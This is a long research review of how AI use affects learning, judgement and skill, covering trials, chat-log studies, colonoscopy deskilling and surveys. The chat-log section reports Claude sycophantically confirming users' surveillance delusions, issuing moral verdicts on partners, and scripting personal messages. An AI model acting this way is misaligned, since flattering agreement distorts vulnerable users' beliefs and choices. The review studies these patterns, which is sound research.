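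The best-known study in this area is probably *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays, using electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through the scalp. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), people who wrote with ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

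These recordings do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone's brain, because people who hand over part of a task have less to do. Someone using a calculator would presumably also show less brain activity than someone doing long division. Kosmyna's team also reported that ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, which would be more worrying. But *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that this result comes from a final session with only 18 people. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) criticises the small sample, the EEG methods, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of transparency, and questions whether others could reproduce the analysis. The study is too weak to support a claim about lasting effects.

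### Trials in which AI helped

Other trials found that people learned more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT or any other AI. These students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and the essays they then wrote unaided were clearer and more relevant to the question.

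Students with AI were more likely to cheat on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most about a third of their lead on it. The weakest quarter of students, judged by their earlier grades or admission test scores, gained almost nothing. As in the other studies, students chose how to use the AI, and results differed by how they used it. Those who had it write for them produced much better essays at first, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students who had never had it. Those who had it explain concepts kept most of their lead on the knowledge tests.

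Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. On average, AI raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations. That is small by Cohen's convention, but larger than the median effect of 0.10 for educational interventions in a large review. Individual results ranged from a loss of 0.19 for the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot to gains of 0.34 or more, including one from an AI tutor based on the course textbook.

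Contractor and Reyes counted only tests that students took without AI. This matters because a score earned with a chatbot's help partly reflects the chatbot's work. Judged by their scores while using AI, the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot would have appeared to learn 48% more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved essays but produced no detectable gain in knowledge, so a review that counted essay marks would have recorded a success. Contractor and Reyes's average has its own bias, because they included only experiments on students. This leaves out Shen and Tamkin's engineers and Liu's online participants, who did worse after using AI.

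The amount of time students spend on the work may explain much of the disagreement. The undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's experiment had a fixed period in a supervised room with little else to do. With AI they worked just as long, but spent less of the time writing and more of it reading and searching. At home they might have finished early and gone out. Contractor and Reyes make this point and do not claim that wider use of AI would raise learning overall. *PAUSE* cites an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with an online tutoring system over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could do for them, and they did worse on such material in later supervised tests. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory*, describes an experiment in which students who had studied with ChatGPT remembered less of the material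 weeks later.

Hints sometimes help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people. Maths help that ChatGPT had written in advance produced a learning gain of 17%, compared with about 2% for people who had no help. The gain from help written by human tutors was not significantly different from the gain from ChatGPT's. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that guides learners towards asking AI for more targeted help. Learners using it gained 1.9 points on a knowledge test, compared with 1.2 for those using a standard assistant, a difference that could easily be chance.

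### Lost or never learned?

Nearly all these trials involved people learning something new. A test of lost skill would have to start with people already good at a task and randomly give some of them AI for months. Liu's second experiment did measure people's initial skill. Those who had asked the AI for answers solved 11 percentage points fewer of the final problems than of the easy ones at the start, while people without AI solved about one point more. But the final problems were harder, and the people without AI had practised in between, so the drop doesn't show that anyone forgot how to add fractions. Contractor and Reyes mention signs of deskilling among endoscopists, but that evidence comes from an observational study.

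*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who practised in a style that the researchers associate with AI use improved more slowly. This was not true of users linked to elite competitions, where contestants may not use AI. The researchers think these competitions select people who use AI to add to their practice instead of replacing it. Nobody assigned users to a practice style, so other differences between them could explain the results.

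The difference between losing a skill and never learning it affects who should worry. The trials apply more to the resident's teenage son, who has yet to learn how to read a planning document, than to the resident, who has read them for years. He needs to attempt some of the work before he sees an answer. She might need only occasional practice, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. If the problem is a passing drop in effort, she would just need a strong enough reason to read the documents.

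### Correcting beliefs without teaching judgement

Doing fractions and playing chess are different from deciding what to believe. The most relevant experiment combined persuasion with a test of judgement, and it grew out of work in which AI persuasion did some good. In 2024, Costello and colleagues asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why, then had a chatbot answer their reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about a fifth, and the change lasted. In a follow-up study, the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade without counterevidence, which suggests that people were responding to the facts.

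Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* whether such conversations also teach people to recognise falsehoods for themselves. Participants attended three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they saw four news headlines with pictures, two real and two fake, and judged whether each was real. They then discussed the headlines with GPT-4o, which searched the web and argued for the correct answer. After giving a final verdict on those headlines, they judged new ones alone. The researchers recruited 105 people and analysed data from the 67 who completed every session and passed the attention checks.

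The AI succeeded in persuading people, and their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average while they had it. Those who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right one kept it in 99%. But when people judged new items alone straight afterwards, they were 15 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this decline was on fake items. Accuracy on real items barely changed, whereas it would have risen if people had simply become readier to call everything real.

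Rani and colleagues conclude that AI "may ultimately degrade" people's ability to detect misinformation, but their other measure gives this less support. People also judged items unaided at the start of each session, before any contact with the AI that day. This better tests what they had carried over from two weeks earlier, and the researchers call it the cleaner indicator. On this measure, accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week four than in week zero, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about two. The result is compatible with a substantial decline, no change or at most a small improvement. Much of the sharper drop after the conversations may therefore reflect tiredness or a temporary reliance on the AI, as the researchers also suggest.

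The experiment had no group that did the same task without AI. People may have become bored by the third session, as with any repetitive task. The researchers also divided only 49 items among the three sessions, so the last set may have been harder. Boredom or harder items could produce a decline unrelated to the chatbot, and harder items could also hide a small improvement. The finding in the paper's full title, that the dialogues "build no lasting discernment skills", is better supported than the claim that they destroyed any.

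The set-up also gave people little reason to learn. Before the experiment, the researchers had removed the six items that the AI got wrong, so trusting it worked very well while it was available. The AI also did the checking. One participant said of looking up sources, "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive in this process". People who did learn to compare several sources would have gained little from this in the final test unless they stopped to search.

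Many participants still felt they had learned something, although the group as a whole had not improved. Rani and colleagues classed 27% as "progressive learners", who began sceptical and came to say the AI had taught them to spot fakes. The categories are loose, since at least two participants appear as examples of two types that are meant to be separate. But if people mistake being corrected for becoming better judges, they will have little reason to practise.

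People may have learned more when the chatbot asked guiding questions. They tended to do slightly worse during those conversations but better on fake items afterwards. The correlation with later accuracy was modest (0.29), and the researchers examined many conversational strategies, so a few such patterns would turn up by chance. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with people's accuracy before the conversation, so the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already reasoning well.

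## Records of real use in chats and clinics

Experiments show what AI does to people in situations researchers design, but finding out how often this happens in ordinary life requires records such as chat logs and medical files. In one week of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, signs that the AI might be distorting someone's beliefs or choices were rare, but at the same rate a large service would have tens of thousands of such conversations a day. After experienced doctors at four Polish clinics began using AI with some patients, they detected less in patients they examined without it, though a later Norwegian trial found no such decline.

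Records can also capture events that are too rare to study in an experiment. If something happens in one conversation in 1,300, an experiment with 1,000 conversations will probably contain one case or none. Few ethics committees would let researchers cause severe cases on purpose.

### Three kinds of distortion

Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million conversations that people had with the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for false beliefs, inauthentic value judgements and actions against one's own values, the three things by which they define situational disempowerment.

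Reality distortion is when the AI encourages a false belief. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were watching them. Claude treated everyday events, such as technical glitches, as proof and used phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain" in its replies.

In value judgement distortion, the user lets the AI make a moral judgement for them. When some users asked whether a partner was manipulating them, Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave, without helping them work out what they wanted from the relationship.

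In action distortion, the user hands over a personal decision or message to the AI. Some users asked what to say to someone they were dating. Claude wrote the whole message, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending it. They appeared to send it almost unchanged and then came back for the next one.

Researchers can rarely tell from a chat log what a person really values or what they did after closing the window. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. They compare this to a doctor, who could disempower a patient by controlling her prescriptions and much of what she knows about her illness, though whether this happens depends on how the doctor behaves. They called disempowerment "actualised" only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user acting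 on a false belief or regretting a message.

The resident created some potential for action distortion when she asked a chatbot for a finished letter about the meadow. If the letter misstated her position, someone reading the log could tell only if she noticed and came back to complain.

### Sorting 1.5 million conversations

To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as requests to fix computer code. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each conversation's potential for every kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic would count as mild, for example, and confirming a delusion as severe. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs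 that the distortion had actually occurred. Finally, the system summarised the behaviour it had found and grouped similar summaries, which produced the examples above.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale of the problem with a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. Multiplying that number by their rates gives the following estimates:

| What the model found | Share of conversations | Number per day |
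|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Actualised action distortion | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | about 0.3% | 300,000 |

Severe potential for the other two distortions was rarer than for reality distortion but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers found no actualised value judgement distortion, perhaps because people seldom say that they have adopted someone else's values.

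These are numbers of conversations, and one troubled person may have many in a day. The estimates also assume that other chatbots behave like Claude and attract similar users. Flattery, at least, varies widely between products, so another company's figures could be much higher or lower.

The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, as did about 5% of those on healthcare or on society and culture. The share was below 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of all use. An average across all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mainly asks for advice about a break-up.

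Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. The most common problem was sycophantic agreement with something the user already suspected. Users usually asked for this confirmation and built on it, and the reality distortion often became more extreme as the conversation went on. Few users challenged what Claude told them, but the rating instructions partly guaranteed this result. Under those instructions, the model had to treat pushback from the user as a reason for a lower rating, so conversations in which people questioned Claude were less likely to be flagged. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the second step of the worry, that people accept AI output unchecked.

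### How far to trust the ratings

The researchers checked the model's ratings against those of one person, who assessed 50 conversations on seven scales. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This agreement is enough to identify broad patterns, but not to measure rare events precisely.

About 1,140 conversations, or roughly 1% of those that passed the first filter, received a severe rating for reality distortion potential. If the model wrongly gave this rating to just one in 200 of the filtered conversations, about half of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. The first filter also made errors in the other direction. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe for some form of distortion or risk factor.

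Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actualised disempowerment a likely lower bound, because people who regret following an AI's advice often won't return to say so. This is reasonable for action distortion, where many of the users they found expressed immediate regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me". It is less certain for reality distortion. Most of those users still believed the false story, and the signs of actualisation included remarks like "this makes so much sense", but some users may have believed the story before the chat.

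The study also did not measure benefits. *Disempowerment patterns*, Anthropic's own summary, describes AI's influence on personal matters as helpful in the vast majority of cases. That may well be true, but a system designed to find distortion could not measure how often Claude talked somebody out of a delusion or gave them the confidence to leave an abusive partner.

### An increase with several possible causes

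Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for trends in 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose during this period, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, which may have contributed to the increase. But the rate rose over several months, and a change of model alone should have caused a sudden jump. People were also rating fewer conversations about software and more about sensitive subjects, but that can't fully explain the increase either, because the rate also rose within the sensitive subjects.

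Among the risk factors, signs that users were vulnerable increased the most. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have begun to rate their conversations. Better technology could also have raised the figures by reducing other complaints. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 50 flagged ones and 250 complaints about broken code. If a new model prevents 150 of those complaints, leaving 850 rated conversations, the same 50 flagged ones rise from 5% to 5.9% of the total. Something like this may have happened, since thumbs-down ratings fell from 24% of all ratings in October 2024 to 16% a year later. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any single cause.

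### Do people like being disempowered?

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to conversations in general, and this was true of all three kinds. This is consistent with the flattery trials, in which people preferred the AI that took their side.

Part of the difference may come from timing. The researchers compared flagged conversations with the average for the whole period, when 79.8% of ratings were positive. But flagged conversations were more common from June 2025 onwards, when about 83% of all ratings were positive, so they would score somewhat above the average even if users had no preference for them. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so a user may have rated it positively for the practical help and paid little attention to the flattery.

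Ratings were well below average when users had sent a message or taken some other action they came to regret, but above average when users had adopted a false belief. People can give a chatbot a low rating only for harm they have noticed, so a company that relies on ratings will learn about the regretted actions but not the false beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training on human preferences would reward disempowering answers. They used a preference model (also called a reward model) trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. They created 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply and generated 32 replies to each. They then selected the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets of these replies, which imitates the effect of increasingly strong training.

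The share of disempowering replies among the preference model's picks barely changed as it chose from larger sets, which suggests that it did not favour them. Training with this model would apparently not make the problem much worse, but it would not fix it either.

One test conversation shows how hard it is to decide what counts as disempowering. A user who was tired, had a report due and hadn't eaten by one in the afternoon asked the AI to "just decide for me". One reply told the user to eat, take a ten-minute break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user. The grading model classed the first reply as disempowering, but the preference model scored it higher, and many people in the user's position would probably prefer it too.

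### What the chat logs cannot tell us

The study used Anthropic's models to judge Anthropic's product, and two of its four authors worked for the company. The rating instructions are public, so researchers with access to other chatbots' logs could repeat the analysis.

More fundamentally, the study had no control group, so it can't show what people would have believed without Claude. A man who thinks his colleagues are spying on him might otherwise have talked to a friend who reassured him, or joined an online forum that made his fears worse. The flattery trials had comparison groups and make it plausible that Claude's agreement did some harm, but they tested ordinary disputes and bad habits rather than delusions.

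The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone over time. About 3,850 conversations, or roughly one in 400, contained signs of moderate or severe reliance on the AI. In some of the severe ones, people asked whether they should shower or eat first, or said that their brain could not "hold structure alone". These people could have lost judgement, or they could already have found everyday decisions very hard, perhaps because of illness or a crisis, and so had good reason to seek help from a chatbot that is always available. Tracking the same users for months could show whether their reliance was growing or their messages were becoming less diverse, but not whether AI was the cause.

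### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

Clinics have better records for testing whether a skill has declined, because they measure doctors' performance the same way before and after adopting AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the percentage of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

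*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a larger trial, the clinics used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in roughly the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

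Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 procedures done without AI. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is large enough to matter to patients, and it persisted when the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, perhaps because the doctors were waiting for it to mark something. This would be a loss of vigilance more than of ability. That explanation is more believable, since doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like.

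### Other reasons for the fall

At about the same time, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which freed up appointments for people on waiting lists. Procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers could not fully adjust for this, because they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. Busier doctors may also have spent less time looking, and the study had no data on how long they took. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

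The results with AI make the fall harder to interpret. In a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If the Polish doctors and their patients had stayed the same, detection with AI should have risen to around 36%. Instead it was 25.3%, slightly lower than the doctors had achieved alone a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or perhaps the doctors had become less vigilant and AI only partly made up for this. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits by comparing it with the unaided performance of doctors who had already become worse through using AI.

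The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls. At one of them the rate fell 12 percentage points from 39.7%, while the two clinics that started at around 22% changed much less. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain why rates fell more at some clinics than at others, but not why the average fell, unless the four clinics' combined results happened to be unusually good in the months before AI was introduced.

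The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, and no fewer cancers. These are the most dangerous growths, but the doctors found too few of them to rule out a moderate decline in detection.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the same journal, interpret the fall as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. Doctors with AI might, for example, spend less effort scanning each image and more on making sure they have seen the whole bowel. The Polish study did not measure whether they improved at anything else. Like Bainbridge, the letter's authors recommend regular practice with the automation switched off, and they also want separate audits of doctors' performance with and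 without it. In a published reply, three of the Polish study's authors wrote that they had designed it "to generate hypotheses rather than to provide definitive conclusions".

### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted procedures that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, as a substitute for the adenoma rate, which requires laboratory results.

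| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly worse after the AI was gone. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had it, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear sign that these doctors had lost skill or learned anything lasting from the AI.

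This evidence against deskilling is useful but limited. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two and a half, so they do not rule out a smaller decline than the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it much, in which case their skills had little reason to decline.

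The less experienced doctors are harder to assess because they were still learning. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and they might have improved over that time without AI. There was no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, so unchanged performance could hide some lost learning. Three of the seven also performed no more than 25 procedures each in the last phase.

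The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore disappear once doctors have worked without AI for a while. If so, it would resemble the brief drop in effort that may explain some of the fractions results. Even temporary deskilling would matter in hospitals that use AI every day, because the system can fail without warning.

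A Japanese study counts somewhat against this explanation. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 doctors who performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, using AI in some and not in others. In the procedures without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who started with low rates did not change significantly. Pedersen and colleagues point out, however, that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a harmful effect of AI.

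The direct evidence that AI weakens doctors' unaided detection comes mainly from one study in four clinics. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review of AI in bowel cancer detection, calls the findings on deskilling inconsistent. Even less is known about doctors who learn with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) combined five trials with 3,158 patients and found that trainees and less experienced doctors detected more adenomas while using AI. The review names the effect on their later work without AI as the priority for future research.

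Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. If half the doctors started with AI and half without, a change in the patients or the season would affect both groups equally, so researchers could separate it from the effect of the AI.

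## Surveys of users and experts

Many headlines about AI and critical thinking come from surveys, which cost less than clinical trials and can cover many kinds of work. In the best-known ones, people who used AI more, or had more confidence in it, reported thinking less critically. But these surveys relied on people's descriptions of their own thinking and can't show whether AI caused the difference. Surveys of experts add informed opinions about harms that nobody has measured yet, though experts disagree most about the worst outcomes.

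### What workers said about their own thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information, who used AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 real tasks, such as drafting an email or checking code, and answered yes or no when asked if they had thought critically about each one. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

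People reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI roughly halved the odds of reporting critical thinking, which would lower a 60% chance to about 43%. Each extra point of self-confidence raised the odds by about 30%, and each point of confidence in evaluating the output raised them by about 36%.

*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) detected no association between people's general trust in AI and whether they reported thinking critically, after accounting for their confidence on the particular task. It concludes that confidence can go with more or less critical thinking, depending on what people are confident about.

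Not thinking critically may sometimes be sensible, since a routine spelling fix leaves little to check. When asked to explain in writing why they had not thought critically, 55 participants said a task was trivial, and 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI. Another 44 lacked time, including a sales worker who had to meet a daily quota, and 58 had trouble checking the AI's answers, often because they didn't know the subject. A yes-or-no question about critical thinking therefore doesn't distinguish people who saw no need to check from those who were unable to.

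The survey also asked whether thinking took more or less effort with AI. People reported less effort in 79% of the relevant examples for organising and summarising ideas, and in 55% for evaluating them. Lee and colleagues caution that participants sometimes confused using less effort with thinking less critically. Because every example involved AI, the 59% figure can't show whether people think critically less often with AI than without it.

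Press coverage went further than the data. The headline of *AI might already be warping our brains* (Berger, 2025) said that a new study warned of judgement left "atrophied and unprepared". Those words come from the study's introduction, where Lee and colleagues summarise Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation. The study did not measure whether anyone's judgement had atrophied.

### A student survey and a disputed correlation

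*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and technology students at five North American universities. The students rated their agreement with statements about their trust in AI, their use of it and their study habits, but took no test of their reasoning. Those who used AI more reported less reflection (−0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less need to understand why things work (−0.21). A student whose AI use is one standard deviation above average would be expected to rate her critical thinking 0.41 standard deviations below average.

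*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed 666 people in the UK, recruited through social media, and reported that frequent AI users had weaker critical thinking skills. Gerlich writes that the survey drew partly on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, which gives people problems to solve. But respondents rate themselves on all eight critical-thinking questions in the published questionnaire, for instance on how often they compare several sources.

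Four of those eight questions also mention AI, including one on how often people question the motives behind information from AI tools. Someone who distrusts AI will probably use it less and question it more, and so score higher for critical thinking even if she is no better at judging anything else. The survey also counted virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as AI, so its results are not specifically about chatbots. Nearly half the participants had doctorates, so they were very unlike the British public.

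The size of the association is uncertain because the article gives two values for the same correlation, −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in the next. If the relationship is linear, AI use would account for about 24% of the variation in critical-thinking scores using the first value and 46% using the second. Another table is supposed to compare critical thinking across levels of AI use, but it has no row for AI use.

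Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that the journal had printed twice by mistake, and it states that the conclusions are unaffected. The new table is meant to show how education relates to "deep thinking activities" such as reading and solving puzzles, but its main figures for education match those in the critical-thinking table to two decimal places. Results for two different measures would almost never match this closely, so at least one of the tables is probably wrong.

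*Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bari, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning with seven short puzzles like those in Shaw and Nave's experiments. People who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience with problems tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.36. But only 22 people took part, and the 95% confidence interval, from about −0.68 to +0.07, includes zero, so there may be no relationship. Other surveys could improve on self-ratings by including such puzzles, which take only a few minutes.

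### How the same correlation could arise without harm

Even a perfect test of critical thinking would not show what caused the correlation between AI use and lower scores. Suppose that AI has no effect on anyone's thinking, and that people who enjoy effortful thinking score higher than people who dislike it. People who dislike the effort are more likely to hand it to a chatbot, so chatbot users would still score lower on average.

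| | Heavy AI users | Light AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoy effortful thinking (score 70) | 25 people | 75 people |
| Dislike effortful thinking (score 50) | 75 people | 25 people |
| Average score | 55 | 65 |

Heavy users score ten points lower on average, and the correlation between heavy use and test scores is −0.5, almost the same as the smaller of Gerlich's two figures. Yet taking the chatbot away from all 200 people would not raise anyone's score, because their way of thinking affects their AI use rather than the reverse. Researchers call this reverse causation. A third factor could also produce such a correlation. For example, a student with a night job may use AI more and reflect less because she is short of time.

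Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing people with similar habits of mind. In the example, heavy and light users who enjoy thinking score the same, and the gap disappears in every row of the table. Lee and colleagues measured participants' general tendency to reflect on their work and adjusted for it. The association between confidence in AI and reported critical thinking remained. Differences in temperament are therefore less likely to explain all of it, although a short questionnaire can't capture temperament fully.

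That adjustment doesn't establish the direction of causation either. People who check an AI's work will find mistakes and may lose confidence in it, while people who never check have no such reason to doubt it. If checking lowers confidence in this way, the survey results would show the same association.

### Why a path model does not settle it

Choudhuri and colleagues analysed their data with a path model, a diagram of arrows between measured quantities with a number on each arrow. Their arrows run from trust in AI to use of AI, and from use to study habits. Researchers choose the direction of the arrows before they fit the model, and the data determine only the numbers, so the directions are not evidence about what causes what.

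A simplified version with three quantities (trust in AI, use of AI and critical thinking) shows why. The number on the arrow from trust to use is 0.64, and the one from use to critical thinking is −0.41. Their product, about −0.26, is the association the model predicts between trust and critical thinking. If both arrows are reversed, so that students who think less critically use AI more and using it leads them to trust it, the model predicts the same association.

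The usual measures of fit compare the correlations a model predicts with those in the data. Both versions of the simplified model predict the same correlations, so they fit equally well. Choudhuri and colleagues also found that their model could predict the answers of students whose data they had set aside. This shows that the pattern is fairly stable, but one factor can predict another without causing it.

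In one case, the researchers' model treats the need for understanding as a result of using AI, but the reverse seems at least as plausible. They describe this need as "a stable difference" in what people find intellectually satisfying. If it is stable, it more likely existed before the student started using AI. They acknowledge that they report associations, not causation, and recommend studies that follow students over time.

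Gerlich's analysis has the same limitation. Gerlich attributes about 60% of the association between AI use and critical thinking to cognitive offloading, but the calculation assumes that AI use comes first. Testing that assumption would take repeated measurements or random assignment, as in the trials that removed AI.

### Feeling that one's mind is getting worse

Surveys are better at recording what people fear. Gerlich also interviewed 50 of the participants, and interviewees of all ages worried about how AI was affecting their thinking. One said, "I feel like I'm losing my ability to think critically." Better-educated interviewees more often said they checked AI's answers against other sources, while one with a high-school education said they didn't have the time or skills to verify them.

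Such comments deserve attention because people may notice changes that a short test would miss. But people can misjudge their own thinking in either direction. In Rani and colleagues' experiment, many participants believed they had become better at spotting fake news, although the group as a whole had not improved. Other people may blame AI for lapses they always had, especially after reading headlines about it. Even a representative poll could show only how many people share the worry, not whether AI has harmed them.

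### What 272 experts expect

Nobody can yet run a trial to test whether a whole society loses its capacity to make its own decisions, so some researchers ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. This lets them learn from each other without simply following the most senior person. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

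The study covered 24 risks. One was loss of human agency and autonomy, and another was over-reliance and unsafe use. For each risk within their expertise, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or comparable damage to democracy. Experts did this once assuming no additional precautions and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

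Loss of human agency was not among the five most severe of the 24 risks. Those five averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5 if nobody took additional precautions. Even with precautions, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was above 5% for every risk, including loss of human agency.

Over-reliance ranked twentieth for severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them. The experts may consider it widespread without expecting it to kill a million people. The researchers suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of the experts' concerns, or that people may find risks outside their own field more striking. More of the experts worried about political and social effects. About 22% chose disinformation and influence as a top concern, and almost as many chose the loss of a shared sense of reality. That loss is closer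 to the fourth step of the worry, in which errors add up across a population.

The experts' typical estimates of harm were near the middle of the scale. They disagreed most about the extremes, and differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. An average can hide this disagreement. If nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and a tenth puts it at 50%, the average is 5.9%, which none of them believes.

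The percentages also have known biases. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. But the researchers also warn that people can picture security disasters more easily than gradual social changes, so the scale may understate a slow loss of judgement that never produces a single identifiable disaster.

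Expert judgement is most useful for deciding what to investigate and identifying the reasons behind a fear. It can also separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. The experts mostly agreed that AI users and the public were highly vulnerable, and better evidence could in principle test this. They assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to AI developers and governments, and much less to the people affected. That is partly a moral judgement, which no survey or experiment on critical thinking could settle.

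## Experiments and simulations of feedback between people and AI

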